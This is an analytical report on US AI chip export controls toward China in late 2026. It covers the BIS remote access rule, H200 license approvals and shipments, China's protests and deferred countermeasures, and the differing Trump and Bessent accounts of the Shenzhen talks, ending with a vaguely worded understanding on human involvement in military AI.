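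Supporters of a new law still have good reasons to want one. It would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself, so the agency would no longer have to regulate it through controls on the chips. A law would also last longer, since a later administration could repeal this rule just as the Trump administration has repealed its predecessor's main chip rule. An earlier Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The House has since passed Michael Lawler's revised version. Its Senate sponsors and cosponsors are the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, Mondaq reports.

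Much of the criticism from industry and free-market groups concerns the bill, but it partly applies to the rule. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* accepts that remote access controls would probably make it harder for foreign adversaries to develop military technology, but warns that they would also limit innovation in the US. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such sweeping American authority over a cross-border service.

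The threshold and the exclusion for American companies in the five countries address some of these objections. American cloud companies can still serve small Chinese customers and expand in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has more to lose, because it sold chips for every data center built for Chinese tenants. The argument about innovation is weaker against this rule than against the bill, because the rule adds few limits on what companies do inside the US.

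The five governments are in an awkward position because they want data centers, and both American and Chinese companies have been paying for them. Tang reports Malaysia's promise about export controls and Singapore's statement on Megaspeed, but both came before the rule, in which the US asks for more than either government had offered. Renting computing power to a Chinese company may be legal in Singapore, unlike smuggling a server through the country on a false declaration, so officials there would be enforcing an American policy against a business that their own country allows.

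### Other measures that month

PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists the remote access rule alongside another new American export restriction, which requires extra licenses for exports to certain companies from 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting. The second rule may be the one that blacklisted Megaspeed, though the matching timing does not prove it. The loss of privileges in the title would be a more direct measure against China's chip industry, but it concerns what Chinese chipmakers can import, not which American chips Chinese AI companies can use.

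## The H200 chip sales to China that remained legal

The remote access rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American AI chips abroad, but it didn't change the policy that let them buy one such chip, the H200, and install it in China. When BIS licenses a sale, it decides which company gets the chips, what kind and how many. By renting in Southeast Asia, Chinese developers had been able to use chips newer than the H200, with no limit on the number and often without the US government knowing who the customer was.

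On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the US would allow sales to China of the H200 and the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200. The chips go first to the US, where the government charges a 25 percent import tariff, and then to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government probably collects the money this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

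### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters most when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip must keep rereading the model's settings as it writes an answer.

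| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently drew the limits around the two products in Trump's announcement, since the MI325X is below the TPP limit by less than half a percent. A chip must also have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule. This stops manufacturers from designing new chips for China just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

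Several conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the US, measured in total processing performance (TPP). For a single product, this is the same as counting chips, so if American customers have received a million H200s since the chip came out, up to half a million can go to China and Macau.

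The chips also may not be for military use or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that no military user gets remote access. The seller must give BIS a list of planned cloud customers that are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or that have parent companies there. A cloud company that receives the chips may not give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the license application unless BIS agrees.

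An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves the US. This should catch a seller that ships chips more powerful than it declared, but it can't show what happens to the chips after they arrive. For that, BIS depends largely on the buyer's promises, and American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data center in China.

A seller that meets every condition gets an individual review but isn't guaranteed a license. BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200s shipped to China from a third country or sold to a Chinese company's data center outside China.

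### What BIS approved

Export license applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November, the date of the Shenzhen meeting, Brian Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of the China applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies across 21 license applications, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The committee highlighted four of the buyers.

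| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | Messaging and games | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | Less than 1% |
| All others | | about 608,000 | 69% |

All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on the list does not by itself prevent a company from receiving American exports. The January rule uses the separate definition of "military end user" in the export regulations, so BIS could approve a sale to Alibaba without breaking its own rule. It is still awkward for one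 part of the government to license large sales to companies that another part considers linked to the Chinese military.

Mast's committee also said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The announcement names no such company, and the accusation concerns what Nvidia requested, not what BIS approved. A BIS spokesperson replied that the figures showed the department's "long track record of transparency with Congress" about H200 licenses, including rejections, though the public saw the records only because a committee chairman released them.

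The committee's entries for the approvals, which permit shipment, are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, so BIS apparently cleared the first sales based on Trump's announcement, before the written conditions took effect.

### Why so few chips reached China

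By January, David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200. Roy (2026) noted this in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* on the day BIS posted its rule. Chinese companies wanted the chip, but their government was reluctant to let them have it.

About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent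 take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

High prices suggest that Beijing's limits, not weak demand, kept the chips out. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules.

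On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its forecast for the next quarter included none. AsiaOne reported that Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. On 20 November an Nvidia spokesperson said that the company's "limited shipments" had been legal and that it had stopped them despite having approvals.

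The sales figure seems too low to account for the reported stockpile. At about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy some 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in earlier quarters, or shipped some that it had not yet counted as sales. Reuters' two sources may also have overestimated the stockpile.

The backlog is the most likely reason for the halt, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong. But the announcement also came five days after Huang resigned and one day after BIS released the remote access rule. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls on the same day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the board's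 chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". A company under several investigations had good reason to give up a small and controversial part of its business. If Beijing opens its border to the chips and Nvidia still does not ship them, politics will look like the better explanation.

### Bessent: no change in policy

Bessent defended the policy in the 20 November CNBC interview in which he also denied that Huang had come up in the talks with Xi. He said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and "the remote access has been curtailed". He saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China.

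According to *貝森特：晶片管制已到位 H200照賣中國*, a Taiwanese report on the interview (陳, 2026), Bessent described the H200 as the threshold for what the US would sell to China and said the policy would continue as planned. When the host pointed out that Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there, he said he did not expect the policy to change. This is consistent with Kress's account, because the government still permitted the sales and Nvidia had chosen not to make them.

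A week after blaming Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, Bessent defended a licensing program that Commerce runs and that a Republican chairman had attacked the day before. Asked about his differences with Lutnick, he said only that everyone was committed to following Trump's directions. As treasury secretary, he was unlikely to criticize Trump's own H200 policy on television the day after the summit.

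### The arguments for and against the sales

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a January press release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump citing jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as reasons to allow the sales. Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

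The strategic version of this argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will lose the customers and income they need to catch up. Beijing appears to agree, since it would have little reason to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong if it thought they wouldn't harm its chip industry.

But Beijing's limits also undermine the policy. If The Information's report is right, Chinese officials let in a modest number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and protect the market for Chinese chips that run models. China would then get much of the benefit of the American chip without becoming as dependent on it as Washington hoped. The financial return is also modest, since a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips raises at most $600 million.

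Critics object that the H200 is old only by Nvidia's standards. According to AsiaOne, Chinese alternatives had yet to match its capabilities. Large numbers of H200s also make up for their lower speed. The 879,868 approved chips have at least as much total processing performance (TPP) as 386,000 B200s, which the US does not want China to have. In under two days, Alibaba's 75,000 could in principle do all the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. The approvals also cover more than three times as many chips as the 240,000 that US officials accuse a network around Alice Huang of diverting to China, according to the *Financial Times*.

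On the evidence up to November 2026, the critics have the better argument about the size of the approvals, though the policy's defenders can say that little harm has followed. The limited harm is mostly because of Beijing, which could change its position at any time. The US would then have to rely on the conditions in the January rule, which nobody has yet tested on a large scale.

### Does the policy fit the remote access rule?

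The two policies' broad aims complement each other well. The January rule limits how many H200s China can buy and requires checks on who uses them. Neither condition has much effect if a company that BIS turns down can rent the same or better chips in Malaysia.

The details fit less well. For example, a Chinese company without military customers might want to use 5,000 chips, far more than the remote access rule's threshold.

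| What the company wants | How BIS reviews the license |
|---|---|
| To buy H200s for its data center in China | Case by case, if the seller meets the January conditions |
| To buy H200s for its own data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| To rent H200s from a Malaysian operator | Case by case |
| To buy B200s for its data center in China | Presumption of denial |
| To rent B200s from a Malaysian operator | Case by case |

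It makes sense for BIS to be stricter about sales of B200s than about rentals, because an operator can cut off a customer that turns out to work for the army, but nobody can recall a chip from China. By the same reasoning, the company's H200s should be safer in Malaysia than in China, yet BIS applies a presumption of denial to the Malaysian sale and reviews the Chinese one case by case.

The H200 exception is probably narrow for political reasons. Trump promised to allow sales to China, and BIS wrote an exception that covered little beyond that promise. Commerce may also want a single channel for H200s, in which every chip passes through the US for testing and the tariff. That would explain the ban on shipments from third countries, but not why a chip could not go to Malaysia once it had been tested and the tariff had been paid.

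The first decisions on rental licenses will show how closely BIS intends its rental policy to match its sales policy. Alibaba already had approval to buy 75,000 chips, nearly a hundred times the number of H200s that triggers the remote access rule. BIS would therefore have trouble justifying on security grounds a refusal to let a Malaysian operator rent Alibaba 1,000 H200s. Approving a rental of 1,000 B200s would give Alibaba access to a chip that BIS would not allow it to buy.

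## How China answered the spying claim and the new rule

Beijing condemned the remote access rule and threatened to retaliate, although it was keeping most of the H200s licensed for its companies off the mainland. Chinese officials made at least five public statements about the spying allegation and the rule between 30 October and 17 November 2026. They offered no evidence and named no law that Washington had broken. China had taken no known countermeasure by early December.

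### What Chinese officials said

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave China's first reply on 30 October, the day after the *New York Times* report. He called the report "groundless speculation" and "an attempt to smear China", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

On 9 November, reporters asked Guo about news reports that Nvidia was investigating Huang after he admitted to an affair. By then the *Times* had reported that the Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, a much more specific claim than its first. Guo was no more specific than before. According to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said the "so-called Chinese spy allegation is groundless" and again called it a smear.

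On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the US should stop inventing spy stories as an excuse for a technology "blockade". She said China's technological progress came from its own innovation and from open cooperation. In the same answer, reported in 每经网's *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026), she said the two governments were in close contact about their leaders' meetings, so China evidently did not want the scandal to spoil the summit.

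BIS released the remote access rule four days later, and on 17 November Guo called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said the US had stretched the idea of national security, abused export controls and interfered in China's trade with other countries. He also said the rule went against "common understandings" between the two sides and that China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) has the fullest English account. Trump was due in Shenzhen within hours, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

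The Commerce Ministry went further that evening, when an unnamed spokesperson said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and disrupted semiconductor supply chains. The spokesperson said China hoped to settle the matter through consultation but would take "countermeasures" if the US persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

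This response was stronger than the ministry's in June, after BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses for advanced chips. Its spokesperson He Yongqian then urged the US to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but the published remarks contain no threat. The November threat deserved more attention than Guo's vaguer promise of "necessary steps" because it came from the ministry that runs China's export controls.

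### Is the spying claim groundless, or a pretext?

A denial from Beijing is weak evidence, because governments usually deny spying whether or not they did it. Guo did not say whether Chinese intelligence had ever been in contact with Alice Huang, and the ministry offered no account of her work that reporters could check. But he had a fair point about the public evidence, since the US officials making the allegation are anonymous and the memo about her alleged recruitment is not public. The allegation is therefore unproven, but that does not show it is groundless.

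Mao's argument about innovation also does little to rebut the spying claim. A country can have excellent engineers and still steal secrets, and an American court has convicted a Ministry of State Security officer, Xu Yanjun, of trying to do so.

No US official is known to have answered these denials on the record. Bessent came closest to agreeing with Beijing on 22 November, when he called Alice Huang "kind of a canard", but he did not suggest that American officials had made up the story to justify chip controls.

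Mao's claim about a pretext is partly right about the politics, since the scandal probably hastened the remote access rule and gave House Republicans an argument for chip legislation. But the rule's central idea predated the scandal, and BIS justified its new country licenses by the risk of diversion, not by spying. "Blockade" also doesn't describe American policy well, since BIS had approved large chip sales to Chinese companies.

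Guo's broader complaint, that Washington uses national security to hold back Chinese industry, is harder to dismiss because the rule commercially favors American cloud companies. But China also uses national security this way. In June it restricted exports to ten American companies after the US added Chinese companies to its list of firms with alleged military ties. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the American listings had made a response necessary and that the measures protected China's national security (羊, 2026, *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms*).

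### "Long-arm jurisdiction"

Chinese officials use the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for applying American law to people and companies outside the US. The term accurately describes the remote access rule, under which a Malaysian data center may need Washington's permission before it gives a Chinese customer more time on chips the data center already owns.

Guo did not say which law or treaty the rule violated. The US holds that its controls follow the product, so a buyer of controlled chips accepts limits on their later use. Many governments dislike this theory, but China applies it too. In its 2024 restrictions on mineral exports to the US, China threatens legal action against organizations and individuals "of any country or region" that pass the Chinese goods on to Americans, according to the text in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026). The June restrictions on the ten American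 companies also bind suppliers in other countries, according to *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026).

In October 2025, China announced even broader controls on rare earths. Companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. China later suspended the controls as part of the trade truce.

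China's complaint is inconsistent with its own record, but not necessarily wrong. Guo's charge of economic coercion is stronger than the legal one, because the US uses the rule to openly threaten governments that fail to stop evasion. Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries that now need special licenses would have a more convincing complaint than China, because the rule burdens them and they have not imposed anything similar on the US.

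American officials are not known to have replied directly to the accusation of long-arm jurisdiction.

### Did the rule break an agreement between the leaders?

This was potentially China's most serious charge, because a broken promise could justify ending the truce. But Guo and the Commerce Ministry did not identify the promise, quote it or say when Trump made it. The Chinese text of the ministry's statement, published in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), refers only to "important consensus".

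Mao had used the same phrase on 12 November, when she spoke of carrying out the leaders' consensus and building a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". If this is what the ministry meant, China was accusing the US of acting against the spirit of the talks. Beijing could reasonably expect no major new chip restriction three days before it hosted Trump, but that expectation did not amount to a US commitment.

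The US may also have given China a private assurance about chips. If so, China would have had good reason to reveal it, or at least hint at its contents, once the US broke it. Bessent's comment on 20 November that "the remote access has been curtailed" suggests that he, at least, did not think any promise prevented the rule.

### What China could have done

China's strongest leverage was its control of minerals that American manufacturers need. In December 2024 it had largely banned exports to the US of very hard industrial materials and of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used to make chips, satellites and weapons. now財經's *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for Biden's expansion of chip controls.

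China suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed to the truce, but only until 27 November 2026, 11 days after BIS released the remote access rule. On 17 November, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) pointed to the approaching deadline. If the Commerce Ministry did nothing, the ban would have returned automatically, without China having to announce a countermeasure.

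On 9 November, the same day Guo called the spying allegation a smear, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Beijing could have canceled the extension after the remote access rule, but reversing a week-old decision would have been a bigger step than letting a suspension expire.

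Another possible tool was a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies, which China published on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for AI models, agents and computing clusters. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

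The draft came out 13 days before the first *Times* report, so it was not a response to the spying allegation or the rule. It would also be a poor way to hurt the US, because leading American AI companies depend little on Chinese models. It might affect Chinese companies more. A developer that wanted to run a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia might need Chinese permission for the model, while the data center might need American permission for the chips.

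China could also punish particular American companies, as it had done twice that year. In June it barred 46 of them from government procurement, as well as restricting exports to the ten. On 5 August it tightened controls on drone exports to the US, put six American organizations on a sanctions list over Xinjiang and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The Commerce Ministry warned at the time that new American restrictions would bring "further countermeasures".

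| Measure | Position at the start of November 2026 | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 rare earth controls | Suspended until November | China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for the US | Suspended until 27 November | China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to the US military | In force since December 2024 | No change |
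| Controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with advance registration | No known link to the US rule |
| Blacklists of American companies | Used in June and August | No known additions over the rule or the allegation |

### What China did

On 24 November, after the summit, China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would keep the minerals ban suspended for another two months, despite China's earlier threat. The official notice, in 新华网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), is dated 23 November, the day another set of American export restrictions took effect. It is one sentence long and does not mention chips.

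Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes it as an effort to avoid escalation. But China may only have been keeping its side of a bargain. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) note that the new date roughly matches the end of the truce, and American tariff relief also runs until January.

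China probably extended the suspension of the ban mainly because of the bargain. If it had let the ban return, Trump could have restored tariffs that cost Chinese exporters far more than the loss of some rented chips. But China still had a choice, and it chose the extension a week after the ministry had accused the US of breaking the leaders' consensus.

The summit is a weaker explanation for China's restraint. In August, only a month before Xi's visit to the US, Beijing announced countermeasures that *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) calls its widest since the 2025 truce. Hosting Trump may have made retaliation more awkward in November, but China renewed the suspension after he had left.

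China was also under little pressure to respond quickly. Existing large rentals can continue until February, and BIS may license some of them after that. The rule also helps Beijing's policy of promoting Chinese chips, since Chinese developers that lose access to Nvidia chips abroad have more reason to buy domestic ones. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if the US "insisted" on its course, leaving itself free to decide later what counted as insisting.

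China's silence by early December does not prove that it had dropped the threat. However, a response to the remote access rule was already slow compared with June, when China retaliated 12 days after the Foreign Ministry protested against the American military list, going by 每经网's date for the protest. Informal retaliation, such as delaying an American company's shipments at customs, would be harder to detect.

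The two-month extensions also preserve China's leverage. The rare earth suspension ends on 10 January 2027 and the minerals suspension on 27 January. Public comments on the remote access rule close between those dates, on 19 January, so China will have to decide on renewing at least one suspension before it knows whether BIS will soften the rule.

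## What Trump and Bessent said about Huang and the talks with Xi

Trump and Bessent gave conflicting accounts of whether Jensen Huang came up in the talks with Xi. Trump first said that he and Xi "did not discuss it", though he might have mentioned it. Two days later Bessent said Huang had not come up. On 23 November, Trump said he had spoken to Xi about Huang "at length". Nobody has said publicly that Trump confronted Xi over the alleged spying.

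### Three answers in six days

| Date (US time) | Who spoke, and to whom | Answer | Which conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Trump, to Jacqui Heinrich of Fox News | "We did not discuss it", but "I might have referred to it just briefly" | Dinner with Xi on 18 November |
| 20 November | Bessent, on CNBC's *Squawk Box* | "No" | The formal meeting on 19 November, and possibly the other talks |
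| 23 November | Trump, to Eamon Javers of CNBC | He spoke "at length about Jensen" | Trump did not specify |

Trump gave his first answer before the formal meeting. Fox broadcast the interview on Wednesday 18 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026), when it was already Thursday morning in Shenzhen. *Trump defends Jensen Huang in China* (Hanson, 2026) quoted it by 12:50 p.m. Shenzhen time. The two presidents met that afternoon, according to 新华网, and the earliest English report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is time-stamped 2:04 p.m. Trump was therefore describing dinner with Xi the evening before, apparently at the APEC welcome banquet.

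Trump said they had talked about AI "the whole evening". By "it" he seems to have meant Huang's downfall, which he called "a tragedy". His answer is consistent with either a passing remark that Xi ignored or a short exchange. Two news outlets made the answer sound more definite by dropping the words "might have". AsiaOne's headline reported Trump as saying that he did refer to Huang's situation, while Twin Cities News Talk's *Trump: Huang Not Discussed With Xi* (2026) reported the opposite.

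CNBC asked Bessent whether Huang had come up in the discussions, and he said "No" without elaborating, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Was Not Mentioned in Latest Talks With China* (2026). The Reuters report that AsiaOne published has a narrower denial, in which Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up in the bilateral meeting. That does not rule out a remark about Huang's talent or his resignation.

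Bessent was probably in the room for that meeting. Reuters says he returned from it, but 新华网 names only the Chinese officials who took part, and no list of the American participants is known. His "No" is good evidence about the formal meeting if he sat through the whole hour, but poor evidence about the dinner, where he may not have been close enough to hear what Trump said to Xi.

The first two answers can therefore both be true, but the third is much harder to reconcile with them. On 23 November, the day Nvidia rehired Jensen Huang, Javers asked Trump whether he minded that Alice Huang had reportedly been in touch with China's Ministry of State Security. Trump replied that he had just left China's president, "so I guess I'm involved also", according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He then said that he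 and Xi had talked about Jensen Huang at length, and that Xi knew little about him except that he was brilliant. RT's *Трамп обсудил с Си Цзиньпином главу Nvidia Дженсена Хуанга* (2026) reported the remark the same day, which helps confirm that Trump made it but not that the conversation happened.

Trump and Xi could have talked at length about Huang after the Fox interview, for example on the sidelines of the summit. They probably didn't spend much of the formal meeting on him, since it lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs. Xi barely knew Huang, so Trump would probably have done most of the talking in any long conversation about him.

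Trump's first account is more believable. He gave it within a day of the dinner, and Bessent's denial roughly supports it. By 23 November Trump was defending Huang's return, and praise from Xi helped his case. He had also used the phrase he attributed to Xi, "brilliant man", about Huang on Fox. Still, Huang's name probably came up somewhere in Shenzhen, because Trump suggested it did on two occasions.

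The Chinese government has not confirmed that Xi said anything about Huang. ifeng's *特朗普：若黄仁勋在美国遭不公，他完全可以去中国* (2026), a Chinese version of the CNBC interview, attributes the praise to "China" rather than Xi and removes the mention of Alice Huang from the interviewer's question about national security. This is weak evidence against Trump's account, since Chinese outlets are careful about attributing unofficial remarks to Xi.

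Trump would have had a precedent for complaining to Xi about spying on companies. Barack Obama did so, and in 2015 the two men agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. But Trump told Fox that he had not heard Alice Huang was a spy, which made it hard for him to protest to Xi about the allegation. His statement conflicts with the *New York Times* report that officials had briefed him about her a year earlier. The briefing may have been vaguer than the *Times* suggested, or Trump may not have wanted to admit to it on the day he was due to meet Xi.

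### Trump's case for Huang

Trump began speaking up for Huang before arriving in China. On 16 November he said he "would not mind" if Nvidia took Huang back and that Huang had "learned a big lesson", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* (2026). In the Fox interview, a day after Nvidia's board ruled out reinstating Huang, Trump said "We have to take care of our geniuses" and that some people could not be replaced.

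AFP's *Trump calls for Nvidia's Huang to be given 'second chance'* (2026) reports that by 20 November Trump was openly calling for Nvidia to reinstate Huang. After the board did so, he praised Huang as a "great patriot and national treasure" (Lee, 2026, *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang*). He was still pleased on 26 November, when he said Huang "calls it his second term". Political Wire's *Trump Says Huang Is Excited About His ‘Second Term’* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of a "bipartisan backlash" over national security.

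Trump argued on CNBC that losing Huang's "brain power" would be a far bigger threat than anything in the spying reports. According to ifeng, he added that Huang could go to China if Americans treated him unfairly, and would greatly improve Chinese technology if he did. Huang's knowledge is valuable, but the government could investigate his contacts without driving him out of the country, and Nvidia could have kept him as a chip designer without making him chief executive.

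Trump also argued that contact with Chinese officials means little because "they speak to everybody", including him. He meets Xi in public, with aides present, so this comparison doesn't answer the anonymous US officials' allegation that Alice Huang worked secretly for an intelligence service while she was close to the head of Nvidia.

Trump also said the government's inquiry had "exonerated" Huang, though he was not sure that was the right word. The Justice Department is reported to have said only that it has no evidence Huang broke the law. Trump was more careful about the national security assurance that Nvidia's board had requested, saying the government gave it "at least with everything we know". *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes this assurance.

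Javers asked whether the previous week's fall in technology shares had influenced him. "Probably so," Trump said, but he added that the long term was more important. EconoTimes reported that by 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29 percent since the end of October. Trump wanted Huang back at work and the market calm, so he had little reason to turn the allegation into a dispute with Xi.

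### What the official accounts contain

Governments usually publish a short summary, or readout, after their leaders meet. The White House published one after the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but is not known to have published one for Shenzhen. The American account of the Shenzhen meeting therefore consists of what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

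China published a readout in Chinese and a shorter one in English. Neither mentions Huang, Megaspeed, chips or the remote access rule. In the Chinese text, Xi said the two countries should lengthen their list of areas for cooperation, shorten their list of problems and manage the differences they could not yet resolve. According to the same text, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The English version leaves these passages out.

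China's account of the meeting doesn't mention Huang, but his name may still have come up. China had called the spying claim a smear and had no reason to include it when describing a friendly meeting.

Beijing had condemned the rule only two days earlier, but it did not repeat the protest in Xi's name, as it did with its warning about Taiwan. Xi may have raised the rule in private. According to Xinhua, he asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could refer to chips but could equally refer to tariffs or soybeans.

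### The understanding on military AI

Bessent described an agreement on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He reworded this twice during the interview, saying first that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

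The first of these three promises covers every military decision an AI system makes, however small. The second covers only major actions, and the third only the launch of major operations. Some warships have guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles by themselves because a sailor would react too slowly. Using such a gun would break the first promise unless switching it on counts as human involvement, but it probably wouldn't break the other two.

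The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person must approve every strike, that a person only watches the system and can stop it, or that a commander chooses the mission and lets the AI pick the targets. The first gives a human much more control than the last.

The two countries may also mean different things by "autonomous". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on weapons, China defined the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that very few real weapons would qualify. The features it listed included that humans play no part in the entire process of carrying out a task and that nobody can switch the weapon off.

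China has not confirmed Bessent's account. In its readouts, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is Xi's statement, not an agreement between the two presidents, and it does not refer to the military. Xi had already told Trump much the same at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

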